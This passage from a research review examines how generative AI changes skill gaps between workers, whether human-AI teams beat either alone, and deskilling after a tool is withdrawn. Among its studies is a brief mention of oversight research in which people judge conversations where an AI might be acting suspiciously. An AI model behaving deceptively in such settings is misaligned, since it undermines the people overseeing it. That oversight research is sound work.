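Below level 4, only the weak worker uses the tool, and each improvement helps that worker catch up. Above level 4, both workers do task 1 equally well, so they differ only in task 2. The strong worker is better at task 2, so a better task-1 tool adds more to that worker's output. The gap returns to its original 4.5 at level 9 and keeps growing after that. Benzell and Myers find that the gap falls and then rises in many of the cases they study.

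The value of each skill changes as well. The next table shows the marginal product of each skill.

| Extra output per unit of skill | No tool | Task-1 tool at level 4 | Task-1 tool at level 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong worker, task 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Weak worker, task 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Strong worker, task 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Weak worker, task 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.33 |

Once a worker delegates task 1, getting slightly better at it adds nothing. Getting better at task 2 adds more than before, because the worker combines that skill with better work on task 1. By the cross-effect test, the tool substitutes for skill at task 1 and complements skill at task 2. This is already true for the weak worker at level 4, when a trial would show a narrower gap between weak and strong workers.

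The two tasks could be writing code and reviewing it. If AI writes code better than juniors but no better than seniors, the gap between them should narrow. If it then writes better code than everyone, the gap should depend on how well they review it. The gap won't necessarily widen, because a tool might learn to review code too. With tools of level 16 for both tasks, both workers would produce 16 and the gap would disappear. But Benzell and Myers point out that this result depends on the model having no third task that only people can do.

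### When workers are good at different things

So far, the strong worker has been better at both tasks. Now suppose worker P has skills of 4 and 1, and worker Q has skills of 1 and 2.25. Without a tool, P produces 2 and Q produces 1.5, so P looks like the stronger worker.

| | No tool | Task-1 tool at level 4 | Task-2 tool at level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (skills 4 and 1) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Q (skills 1 and 2.25) | 1.5 | 3 | 2 |
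| P's lead | 0.5 | −1 | 2 |

A tool for task 1 helps Q, who is bad at task 1, and lifts Q above P. A tool for task 2 helps P more than Q and widens P's lead. So tools of equal quality can have opposite effects on the relative performance of the same two people.

A researcher who compares only the spread of output before and after could also miss the change altogether. If the task-1 tool is at level 2.78, P still produces 2 and Q produces 2.5. The difference is 0.5, as it was before, but Q now produces more than P. Benzell and Myers therefore recommend following individual workers over time.

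In American survey data, Benzell and Myers found a correlation of 0.61 between people's scores on the verbal and mathematics parts of the SAT, a university entrance test. The correlation was positive in every industry and occupation they examined, ranging from about 0.3 to nearly 0.8. If skills at most office tasks are similarly correlated, and AI has so far been better than the weak workers but not the strong ones, the model predicts the narrower gap between the two groups that most trials have found.

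The correlation inside a firm can differ from the one in the population. If a firm hires only people of about the same overall ability, anyone who is worse than their colleagues at one task must be better at the other. Under the strong assumption that firms sort workers perfectly in this way, Benzell and Myers show that the correlation within a firm is always negative. Real firms sort people much less neatly, but this effect is still a reason not to apply a result from a selective consulting firm to a whole population, or the Argentine result to one firm.

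The model also assumes that workers know when the tool is better than they are. The consultants who accepted a wrong answer from GPT-4 in the BCG trial didn't know this, and the weaker Kenyan owners probably didn't either. When people delegate badly, a tool can lower their output, which never happens in the model.

### Skill at using the AI

Benzell and Myers leave out differences in how well people use the tool, and acknowledge that this could change their predictions. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) tried to measure these differences among 179 students at Texas A&M University, most of them engineering undergraduates. The students spent at least three hours a day for three days learning about large language models. A randomly chosen group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the others could use anything except language models. Everyone took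 a test without AI before and after.

The ChatGPT group scored 56 percent on the final test and the other group 48 percent. Students with higher grades or better scores on the first test didn't benefit significantly more or less from ChatGPT than others. Students with more "AI Interaction Competence", the skill of writing precise prompts, checking the answers and refining the questions, benefited significantly more. Beginners with this skill gained a lot from ChatGPT, much more than beginners without it.

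The gap that researchers report depends on which skill they measure. Anand and Idan found that ChatGPT widened the gap between students who were more and less skilled at using AI. If they had sorted students only by prior knowledge, they would have reported that the gap stayed about the same.

The evidence that skill with AI matters more than prior knowledge is only suggestive. With 179 students, the trial could easily have missed a real difference between students with more and less prior knowledge (p = 0.2). Twenty students dropped out of the group without ChatGPT and nine dropped out of the group with it, so the students who finished may have differed between the groups. It's also unclear how Anand and Idan measured skill with AI, since the paper lists it among the students' self-assessments but later describes it as inferred from their behaviour. The test was about language models, so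 students who were good at using them may have had an advantage.

Skill with AI may also be easy to supplement. Some beginners in the ChatGPT group got a map showing which topics to study and in what order. They averaged 45 percent, compared with 38 percent for beginners with ChatGPT alone, and their scores were less spread out (a standard deviation of 14 points instead of 22). Both differences are only borderline significant, but the map seemed to help most where skill with AI was lowest. A fourth hour of study each day made no difference.

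### Ways to mismeasure the gap

A maximum score can narrow the measured gap between weak and strong workers even when both improve equally. On a test out of 100, an expert who starts at 90 can gain at most 10 points. Cruces and colleagues checked for this and found that, among people with AI, 13 percent of the less educated and 21 percent of the more educated scored in the top band, from 9.75 to 10. That is too few to explain most of the narrowing. But the maximum score limited a larger share of the more educated group, so the remaining gap of 0.14 may understate the true gap.

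Noy and Zhang's scale stopped at 7, so someone who got a 7 on the first task couldn't improve their grade. Their strong writers still finished ten minutes sooner, which the grades didn't measure. But sometimes quality does stop mattering above a certain level. If a press release only has to be good enough, an employer has no use for a better one, and an excellent writer's extra skill is worth less once everyone can produce a good one.

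Luck in the first test can also look like compression. Suppose researchers sort people into a weak and a strong group by their scores on a test, and the groups average 40 and 60. If half of the difference between people's scores is luck, the groups will average about 45 and 55 on a similar test, even without AI. The gap halves from 20 to 10 because luck in the first test doesn't carry over to the second, an effect called regression to the mean. Now suppose AI halves the remaining gap, to 5. A researcher who compares AI users only with their own first scores will conclude that AI cut the gap by three quarters, when it only halved it.

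A control group solves most of this problem, because regression to the mean affects people with and without AI alike. Noy and Zhang's first test was noisy, with a correlation of only 0.44 between two graders' marks for the same piece, so 0.41 probably underestimates how much a strong writer's advantage normally persists. But the noise doesn't explain why the advantage was so much smaller in the ChatGPT group. Otis and colleagues had a control group and also averaged three surveys before sorting the businesses, which reduces the noise. Anand and Idan's data show why a control group matters, because even among students without ChatGPT, those with the lowest first scores improved the most. Anand and Idan attribute this to having more room to improve, but regression to the mean would produce the same pattern.

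The choice between points and ratios can reverse a finding. In the two-task example, the level 16 tool widens the gap in points but halves the ratio. Which measure is better depends on the question. If a firm pays by the unit, the tool increases the difference in pay between the strong and weak workers. If the firm wants to know how many weak workers could replace the strong one, the number falls from four to two.

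Otis and colleagues analysed their results both in raw amounts of money and on a scale close to a logarithm, which measures proportional changes. They emphasise the raw amounts because an equal percentage gain means very different sums for a small business and a large one. The results on the logarithm-like scale were weaker, which they attribute to businesses that reported no revenue or profit, because the scale turns those zeros into extreme values. This explanation is reasonable, and it helps that they had listed both analyses in advance, but the Kenyan result is less robust than it appears from the headline percentages.

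Finally, researchers often sort workers by tenure because firms already record it, but tenure is a poor stand-in for skill. Long-serving staff may know the product better, but they may have different duties or, as in the Microsoft trial of Copilot, be slower to adopt a new tool. Education has similar problems. In the Argentine experiment, 77 percent of the more educated group had used AI before, compared with 68 percent of the less educated group. Cruces and colleagues also mention an unpublished British study in which, without AI, more educated people did no better than others, so AI had no education gap to close.

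Even a precise test of total output can fail to reveal the skills that matter. For example, if one worker has skills of 4 and 9 and another has skills of 9 and 4, both produce 6, so the test would put them in the same group. With a task-1 tool of level 16, the first produces 12 and the second 8.

### What compression alone can establish

If a well-run randomised trial finds compression, it shows that on those tasks, the differences between people that the researchers measured beforehand matter less with that model than without it. The model therefore substitutes for whatever skill the measure captured, at least when people go from having no model to having that one.

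A narrower gap alone doesn't show how each group's performance changed. In the invented example at the start, the gap fell from 40 points to 20 because AI raised the novice from 40 to 70 and the expert from 80 to 90. The gap would also fall to 20 if AI raised the novice to 50 and lowered the expert to 70, but then an employer should probably take the tool away from its experts. Something similar happened at Alibaba, where the customer ratings of the best support agents fell when they got an AI assistant. Researchers should report each group's results as well as the gap.

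A narrower gap between weak and strong workers doesn't show whether the weaker workers got better at the job. Noy and Zhang could show that their participants were mostly handing in ChatGPT's work because they graded ChatGPT's answers separately. Without those grades, the same narrowing might have looked like evidence that ChatGPT had helped weak writers write better.

Compression also isn't enough to predict the effect of the next model, or of AI on pay gaps between occupations, because a trial within one job doesn't measure those gaps. To predict the next model's effect, Benzell and Myers suggest measuring each worker's skill at each task separately and comparing it with the tool's ability. This would cost more than a single test, but it would show which workers the tool has already overtaken on which tasks, and therefore where a better version is likely to help. In the two-task example,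 a firm that tested only total output would see the gap shrink from 4.5 to 3 with the level-4 tool, and might decide that training in task 2 was no longer worth paying for. But with the level-16 tool, that training would be worth twice as much to both workers.

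## Whether a person and a model together beat either alone

A model-alone baseline, such as the grades that Noy and Zhang collected for ChatGPT's own answers, shows whether the person adds anything. Suppose a doctor gets 60 percent of diagnoses right alone and 75 percent with a model. If the model gets 65 percent right by itself, the doctor and model together beat it by 10 points. If it gets 85 percent right, they do 10 points worse than the model alone. The doctor's uplift is 15 points in both cases, so a trial that only compares doctors with and without the model can't tell the two cases apart.

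Most experiments compare people using a model only with people working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI, and only 171 of those results included a score for the AI alone. Uplift, the gain over a person working alone, is sometimes the right thing to measure, for example where the law requires a person to make the decision. But an employer who is free to run the model alone also needs to know whether adding a person improves on the model's results.

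### What the experiments up to 2023 found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024, *Nature Human Behaviour*) is a meta-analysis and the best-known evidence on joint gain. It combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Most of the AI systems were older prediction or classification software, not chatbots.

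The experiments gave 370 results on many different scales. To combine them, the researchers used Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – tasks that involve choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
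| – tasks that involve creating something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| – person better than the AI alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| – AI better than the person alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, AI helped people, but the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. The average effect size was g = −0.23, which puts the average joint score at about the 41st percentile of the better one's scores if scores follow a bell curve. The average effect for creative tasks was positive and significantly higher than for choosing between options, but it rests on only 34 results, so it could be zero.

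Results differed most according to whether the person or the AI was better alone. One of the papers in the meta-analysis tested people on several tasks with the same interface and an AI that was right 73 percent of the time. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55 percent and the pair scored 69, less than the AI alone. On identifying birds in photographs, people alone scored 81 percent and the pair scored 90, more than either alone.

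Someone who follows the AI equally often whether it is right or wrong, as in the simple model of the BCG consultants, can't produce a joint gain. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves, which would explain why the results differed between the bird and hotel review tasks. The people judging hotel reviews did have room for a joint gain. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the AI's, at least one of the two would have been right about 88 percent of the time.

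The comparison with "the better of the two" is slightly too strict. If a person and an AI are equally good but score 68 and 72 by chance, the pair has to beat 72 to count as better. This probably explains little of a difference as large as −0.54, but it could matter when the two are closely matched.

The experiments also gave people few chances to learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the same 74 papers and found that most didn't tell participants whether their answers were right. Explanations from the AI were associated with a joint gain when people got this feedback and a loss when they didn't, but the pattern is only suggestive because the experiments differed in many other ways. The average effect may also have been changing over time. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the results from 2022 and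 2023 alone showed no overall effect in either direction.

But the average is still negative with generative AI. The 2026 analysis, which shares almost no studies with the earlier one, found that pairs beat people alone by 0.53 but did worse than the better of the person and the model alone by 0.35 (confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some errors are likely. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to appear, so many of the models tested must be weaker than current ones. If losses are largest where the AI is stronger, the same experiments might show larger losses today.

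Joint results were better in the 2026 analysis when the person and the AI did different parts of the work. The 2024 analysis had only three experiments that fixed such a division in advance, too few to tell whether the same was true.

### When a model starts to help, and when the person gets in the way

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* offers a theory of why joint gain might disappear as models improve. In this theory, a person estimates something uncertain, such as how ill a patient is. The person and the model each have some evidence, and a more capable model has more. The overlap, λ, is the share of the model's evidence that the person already has.

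In this theory, the person's one mistake is to treat the model's advice as independent of their own evidence. If a doctor and a model read the same X-ray and agree, the doctor thinks two sources have confirmed the diagnosis, when the X-ray is the only source. The more their evidence overlaps, the more harm this double-counting does.

This gives two thresholds. Above the lower one, the person does better with the model than without it. Above the upper one, the model does better alone than the person does with its help. The lower threshold is

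τ_aug = (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1),

where τ_H is the strength of the person's evidence and τ₀ the strength of what anyone would know beforehand, such as how common the disease is. If less than half of the model's evidence overlaps with the person's, the formula gives a negative number, and even a weak model helps. Above one half, a weak model does harm, because double-counting costs more than the new evidence is worth.

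The next table shows this calculation with τ₀ and τ_H both set to 1, so a model with a capability of 1 is exactly as good as the person.

| Overlap | Model starts to help at | Model is better alone above | Capabilities that allow a joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | any capability | 2.56 | up to 2.56 |
| 50% | any capability | 1.41 | up to 1.41 |
| 67% | 0.67 | 1.11 | 0.67 to 1.11 |
| 75% or more | never better than both | 1 | none |

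More overlap narrows, from both ends, the range of model capability in which the pair beats either alone. At 75 percent overlap the range disappears, and beyond that a hospital should use the doctor alone until the model becomes better than the doctor, and then the model alone. With little overlap, the pair can still beat a model that is more than twice as capable as the doctor.

Combining a person's judgment with a model's can help a great deal when the two use different evidence. Suppose a disease affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and a model each detect 70 percent of cases and wrongly flag 1 percent of healthy people. If we know only that the doctor's result is positive, the chance that the patient has the disease is about 6.5 percent. If both results are positive and the doctor and model used separate evidence, the chance is about 83 percent. If they used identical evidence,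 it stays at about 6.5 percent.

A model that scores better on a benchmark may not be more helpful to a given user, because the improvement may be in things the user already knows. The theory also predicts that the overlap between model and user stays roughly constant from one model to the next, as long as the models draw on the same kinds of sources. A new kind of input, such as live video of the patient, could change that overlap.

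The upper threshold exists only because of the person's mistake. Someone who knew exactly which evidence they and the model had in common could discount it, and adding such a person would never make the result worse. Training people to do this, or showing them which part of the model's advice is new, would raise the threshold. But the theory covers only one kind of mistake, and it assumes that using the person costs nothing. It is consistent with the meta-analysis's finding that joint results are worse where the AI is stronger, but so is the simpler explanation that people ignore good advice.

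### Skill at the task and skill with the model

The theory holds the person fixed, but some people may be better than others at combining their own judgment with a model's. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) tried to measure this ability separately from skill at the task. They used existing data on 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered three questions alone, then nine more while chatting with a randomly assigned model, either GPT-4o or Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

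In Riedl and Weidmann's study, people alone got 55.5 percent of questions right, GPT-4o alone 71 percent and Llama alone 39 percent. After adjusting for question difficulty, Riedl and Weidmann estimated that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 points and Llama by 16. (Their earlier project page gives 29 and 23.) They call these gains "synergy", but the gains are uplift, because they are measured against the person alone. Adding them to 55.5 gives about 80 percent with GPT-4o and 72 percent with Llama. Compared with the better performer alone, the joint gain is roughly 8 points with GPT-4o, where the model was better, and 16 with Llama, where the person was. These joint gains are approximate because they mix adjusted and unadjusted figures.

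The gap between the two models was 32 points when they worked alone and about 6 when they worked with people. Someone who compared only their solo scores would greatly overestimate how much the choice of model matters to users.

To separate the two kinds of skill, Riedl and Weidmann used item response theory, a method that test designers use to estimate people's ability and the difficulty of questions at the same time. The chance of a right answer depends on ability minus difficulty:

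P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

If a person's ability equals a question's difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50 percent, and if ability is one unit higher, it's 73 percent. Riedl and Weidmann gave each person two abilities, θ for working alone and κ for working with a model, and gave each question a difficulty for each condition. This version predicted held-back answers far better than one with a single ability per person.

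The correlation between solo ability and ability with a model was 0.34, but the estimates of solo ability are noisy because they use only three questions per person. Among people who answered six questions alone, the correlation was 0.64, with an interval from 0.48 to 0.79. Even at 0.79, solo ability would leave about 38 percent of the variation in ability with a model unexplained. Working with a model therefore seems to be a separate skill, but it may be much less separate than 0.34 suggests.

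By the cross-effect test, the models substituted for solo ability. On the formula's scale, an extra unit of solo ability was worth 1 when people worked alone and 0.46 when they worked with a model. But the part of κ that solo ability didn't predict added slightly more on questions where the model was more often right. This implies that a better model would make the ability to solve problems alone less valuable and the ability to work with models more valuable. Riedl and Weidmann inferred this from differences between questions, so a trial of the next model would give stronger evidence about that model.

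Some results also suggest that people did more than copy the model. People improved even on questions that the model couldn't solve alone. On questions that both the person and the model would probably have gotten wrong, the pair scored about 5 points higher than whichever of the two was more accurate on that question.

As a check, Riedl and Weidmann applied a similar analysis to an older dataset of 1,621 people who saw an AI's advice and an explanation but couldn't reply. Those people did worse than people working alone on every question that the AI got wrong. So the gains in the chat experiment aren't just a product of the statistical method. Conversation may help people catch errors, though the two datasets also used different tasks and AI systems.

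It is less clear what makes someone good at working with a model. Riedl and Weidmann used language models to rate how far each person's messages took account of what the AI knew and could do. People with higher ratings got better answers from the AI and did better when working with it, but they did not do significantly better alone. Since the ratings come from the same prompts that produced the answers, they may partly measure good prompting. Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge they can't show that taking the AI's perspective causes the gains.

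The questions had a maximum score, which limits how much skilled people could gain. The models are also old now, and a current one would probably get most of these questions right by itself, leaving little room for a person to improve on its score.

### Who makes the final decision

The same people and model can produce a joint gain or a loss depending on how they divide the work. In the stock-ordering experiment from *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, 69 people in a classroom each managed three products, one under each of three arrangements. The researchers also ran the algorithm and the language model without a person. Scores measure profit on a common scale.

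| Who decided how much to order | Average score |
|---|---|
| Algorithm, with no person or language model | 0.376 |
| Person, after seeing the algorithm's advice | 0.466 |
| Language model, after seeing the algorithm's advice | 0.482 |
| Person, after seeing the language model's recommendation and reasons | 0.534 |
| Language model, with guidance from the person every four periods | 0.464 |

People improved the results when they made each decision themselves. When they only gave occasional guidance, the score was slightly lower than the language model's score alone, though that difference could be due to chance. Those who made each decision could step in when the model made a mistake, such as failing to detect that an order would never arrive.

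An average gain doesn't show that individual people beat both their own unaided score and the model's. The researchers couldn't check this directly because nobody managed the same product both with and without the model, but they could calculate a minimum. Suppose the model alone scores 0.48, and 70 percent of people score above 0.5 with it, compared with 30 percent without it. At most 30 percent of people would have passed 0.5 unaided, so at least 40 percent passed it only because of the model's help, and they also beat the model's score of 0.48. By this reasoning, at least 30 to 60 percent of participants, depending on the product, did better with the model than they or it would have done alone.

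### Choosing between two answers

People and models can also answer questions separately, with a rule that picks one of their answers to each question. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using 1,886 questions about knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. Their project aims to find ways for people to help oversee AI systems that already outperform them. More than 420 people recruited online answered the questions, as did GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model.

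On the questions in the final comparison, the model got 68.9 percent right and a majority vote of people got 49.9 percent. Using the person's answer when the model was unsure and the person was confident raised the score to 69.3 percent. This 0.4-point gain over the model alone is too small for a study of this size to distinguish from zero.

Choosing between a person's answer and the model's could improve accuracy only a little, because people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 percent of the questions. A perfect rule for choosing would have reached about 78 percent accuracy. The actual rules fell far short because the model was often as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the deception questions, its confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. The rules used the model's answer at least 93 percent of the time.

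Xu and colleagues then tried helping people with the questions the model was least confident about. Showing them its two most likely answers, with explanations, raised their accuracy from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, just above the model's 37.7. People were mostly adopting the model's correct answers rather than catching its mistakes, since their accuracy rose by 17 points on questions it had got right but by only 5, which could be chance, on those it had got wrong.

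In another version, the model split each question into parts and passed the ones it was unsure of to a person. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long documents but lowered it by about 42 on graduate-level science questions. It didn't improve or worsen the detection of deception, apparently because the model split up the wrong thing. For example, given a conversation in which an AI might be acting suspiciously while giving gardening advice, the model asked people about the gardening instead of the AI's behavior.

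These results might be better with experts, since ordinary online participants had little chance of answering the science questions correctly. People were also better than the model at spotting some kinds of manipulation, so they could contribute more on such tasks if there were a good way to tell when to ask them.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) gives a formula that predicts a pair's accuracy from the person's accuracy, the model's accuracy and how well the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a person is right 70 percent of the time. Model A is also right 70 percent of the time, and it is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one 92 percent of the time. Model B is right 80 percent of the time, but it is more confident in the right answer only 64 percent of the time. The formula predicts 84 percent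 accuracy for the person with model A and 81 percent with model B, so the person does better with the less accurate model.

The formula assumes that the person knows how reliable they and the AI are and always picks the likelier answer, which real people won't do. But Li and Steyvers also ran an experiment in which 110 people judged which colour of dot was most common on a screen. People made better decisions when the AI's confidence was a better guide to its accuracy.

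Combining answers can work well when people and models make different mistakes. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, researchers pooled over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 realistic case descriptions. Groups that mixed doctors and AI models were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models, because the doctors' and models' errors tended to cancel out. Part of that advantage may come from having several opinions, which a single doctor using one model doesn't have. The doctors also had expertise that the online participants in Xu and colleagues' study lacked.

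### Chess

Chess has the longest record of people working with machines that were becoming better than them. As *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recounts, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a single game in February 1996, but Kasparov won the match 4 to 2. In May 1997, an improved Deep Blue won a rematch 3½ to 2½. Kasparov then promoted "advanced chess", in which each player could consult a chess program. People called these teams centaurs. According to *The Rise and Fall*, a history on a personal website, the first such event was in 1998, and an annual series in León, Spain, ended in 2002.

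In centaur chess, the person was meant to supply strategy while the program calculated. Programs were already stronger than any person, but centaurs beat both the best people and the best programs playing alone in a series of "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008, according to *Modeling the Centaur* (2024). As programs improved further, the person's contribution shrank. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* warns that advice that helped an imperfect program may have no effect on a stronger one, or make it play worse.

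It's hard to tell when centaurs stopped outperforming programs alone, because that would take regular matches between centaurs and each year's strongest programs. What the history shows is also disputed. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, argues that centaur chess was neither simply a success nor simply a failure, and that people's contribution can move to another part of the work instead of disappearing. Kasparov described freestyle players who made up for weaker chess with skill at running several programs at once. If that's right, programs first replaced skill at chess while complementing skill at using programs, and later made the second skill less valuable too.

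*Modeling the Centaur* found that some potential for joint gain may remain in chess. It combined Leela, a very strong program, with Maia, a program trained to play like a person, and tested how well the team could do if something chose between their moves. A perfect judge could gain a lot, but an expert could identify only a small part of the positions in which the weaker player's move was better. Xu and colleagues met the same obstacle, though the machine's lead is much larger in chess. Since both players were programs, the result doesn't show what a grandmaster would add.

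### Joint gain is known only afterwards

All of these tests need the right answers, which aren't available when someone has to decide. Ferrario and colleagues raise this objection to using joint gain as a standard. A doctor with a patient can't check whether the doctor and model together are beating either alone on this case, and if the right diagnosis were known, the doctor wouldn't need the model's advice. The usual definition also gives only a yes or a no for a whole set of cases, so a hospital could get a yes even if the pair did worse than the doctor alone for, say, patients with darker skin.

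Ferrario and colleagues reply that past joint gains are evidence that a way of working is reliable. A patient who can't judge a diagnosis could still reasonably trust it more if doctors of the same kind, using the same model in the same way, had done better on many earlier cases than either the doctors or the model alone. They treat this as one sign of reliability, along with whether the process meets professional standards and stays accurate when the model or the patients change. The problem with a yes-or-no measure is easier to solve, since researchers can report the size of the gain and compare it with the time and effort it took. A 2-point gain that adds ten minutes to each appointment may not be worth the extra time.

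The reply is convincing for a settled arrangement, but AI models change often. If the hospital replaces its model every six months, most of its record will describe a model it no longer uses. If the new model does better alone but the doctor trusts it only as much as the old one, a joint gain could become a loss. Benchmarks that include a human user, such as CentaurEval, and proposals to track joint gain across models are partly attempts to keep the record up to date. Until the hospital has tested the new model alone on cases with known answers, it can't tell whether the doctor is still improving the result.

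## What users can do when the model is taken away

A hospital that replaces its model, or loses access to it for a day, needs to know what its doctors can do by themselves. Their scores with the model don't show this. Suppose three trainee auditors each start out finding 50 percent of the errors in a set of accounts alone and 80 percent with a model's help. Six months later, all three still find 80 percent with the model. Without it, the first finds 65 percent, the second 50 and the third 40. The first trainee has gained skill, the second has stayed the same and the third has lost some, but the model makes up the difference when they use it.

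A withdrawal test would tell the three apart, but researchers also need a control group that never had the model. If similar trainees who worked without it now find 70 percent of the errors, even the first trainee has learned less than expected. So "AI harms skill" can mean that people get worse than they were, or that they improve less than they would have without it. Most experiments measure the second effect because they last a few hours at most and test people on something new to them.

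Users also need to be tested without access to the model. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), students did worse on maths word problems in supervised tests after ChatGPT's release but appeared to do better in unsupervised ones. The unsupervised scores alone would have suggested progress. The paper compares different years of students, so other changes may have contributed to these results.

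### School students with two kinds of tutor

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) describes the best-known withdrawal test. Nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey practised maths in three groups. One group used GPT Base, a chat tool much like ChatGPT with GPT-4. Another used GPT Tutor, a similar tool that used teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers. The control group had only its usual course materials. All the students then took an exam on similar problems without AI.

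During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48 percent above the control group's average, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127 percent above it. In the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17 percent below the control group's average, and the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as the control group. GPT Tutor therefore greatly improved practice scores without measurably improving what students could do afterwards.

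Bastani and colleagues think students used GPT Base as a "crutch". Most simply asked it for the answer. GPT Base was right only 51 percent of the time, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, so some of the harm may have come from wrong answers rather than lack of practice. GPT Tutor also had input from teachers, which makes it hard to tell how much the hints alone protected learning. A current model would make far fewer mistakes in school maths, but that might make copying its answers more tempting.

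### Developers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study for Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested 52 working programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. Everyone had instructions and web search, and a random half also had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI.

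In the first pilot, 35 percent of the control group used AI even though they weren't supposed to, and about 25 percent still did after stricter warnings. Some people also used it for the quiz. Shen and Tamkin moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

In the main study, people with the assistant were not significantly faster. They averaged 50 percent on the quiz, according to Anthropic, compared with 67 percent for the control group. Shen and Tamkin report a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Because the study had so few people, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 27 percentage points.

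The largest difference was on debugging questions. The median person in the control group had hit three errors while working, compared with one for the median person with AI. Shen and Tamkin think that fixing those errors taught the control group how Trio works.

The researchers also grouped 24 of the AI users by how they had used the assistant. Among the 12 who came to rely on it to write or fix their code, group averages ranged from 24 to 39 percent. Among the 12 who asked for explanations or asked only conceptual questions, they ranged from 65 to 86 percent. The 86 percent average came from a group of two people. The largest of these groups, seven people who asked only conceptual questions, averaged 65 percent, about the same as people without AI. Since people chose how to use the assistant, the more capable or curious ones may have asked better questions.

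The programmers learned less about one library, Trio, in about an hour. They had been told to finish as fast as they could and had no reason to expect to use Trio again. In a blog post, *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke objected that readers were treating the result as proof that AI makes people "slower and dumber", but it proves neither.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

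The programmers were new to Trio, so that study could not show the loss of an existing skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for such a loss among 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. It measured their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer.

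In late 2021, the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. They used it on some days but not others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the introduction. The detection rate fell from 28.4 percent of 795 examinations to 22.4 percent of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

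This study is observational. All four centres introduced the software within three weeks of each other, so there was no comparison group of endoscopists without it. Poland also suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed capacity for patients on the waiting list. The total number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The endoscopists may have been more hurried, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found a decline, but had no data on how long each examination took.

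The examinations with AI give a reason for doubt, because their detection rate was 25.3 percent, also below the 28.4 percent from before the software arrived. If the endoscopists had only become worse at working without AI, we might expect the rate with AI not to have fallen. The fall in both suggests that something else may have changed, though the endoscopists could also have become less attentive in general.

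The choice of baseline also affects the measured uplift. A trial that began after the software arrived would have shown a 2.9-point gain from AI, with rates of 25.3 percent with it and 22.4 percent without it. If the earlier 28.4 percent is the right baseline, the examinations with AI were 3.1 points worse. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials of such software may overstate its benefit if the doctors in them have become worse at working without it.

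By contrast, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary in the journal *Endoscopy* on a different study of such software, calls that study's result reassuring. For now, the Polish study is weak evidence that AI caused the decline, but a good reason to run a trial that randomly assigns endoscopists, rather than days, to AI or no AI.

### Apprentices working beyond their training

*Task Expansion with Generative AI* (Brosch, Langer and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment with 673 final-year IT apprentices at twelve German vocational schools. A random half could use ChatGPT, and the control group had no internet, as in their official exams. Each apprentice did one task from the curriculum and two that normally require more advanced training. Germany standardises the curriculum nationally, so the researchers could tell which tasks went beyond it.

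ChatGPT raised the share of available points that apprentices earned by 26 to 31 percentage points on the harder tasks, and by up to 44 on the curriculum task. It also made them more likely to hand in an answer at all, especially on the tasks the control group found hardest.

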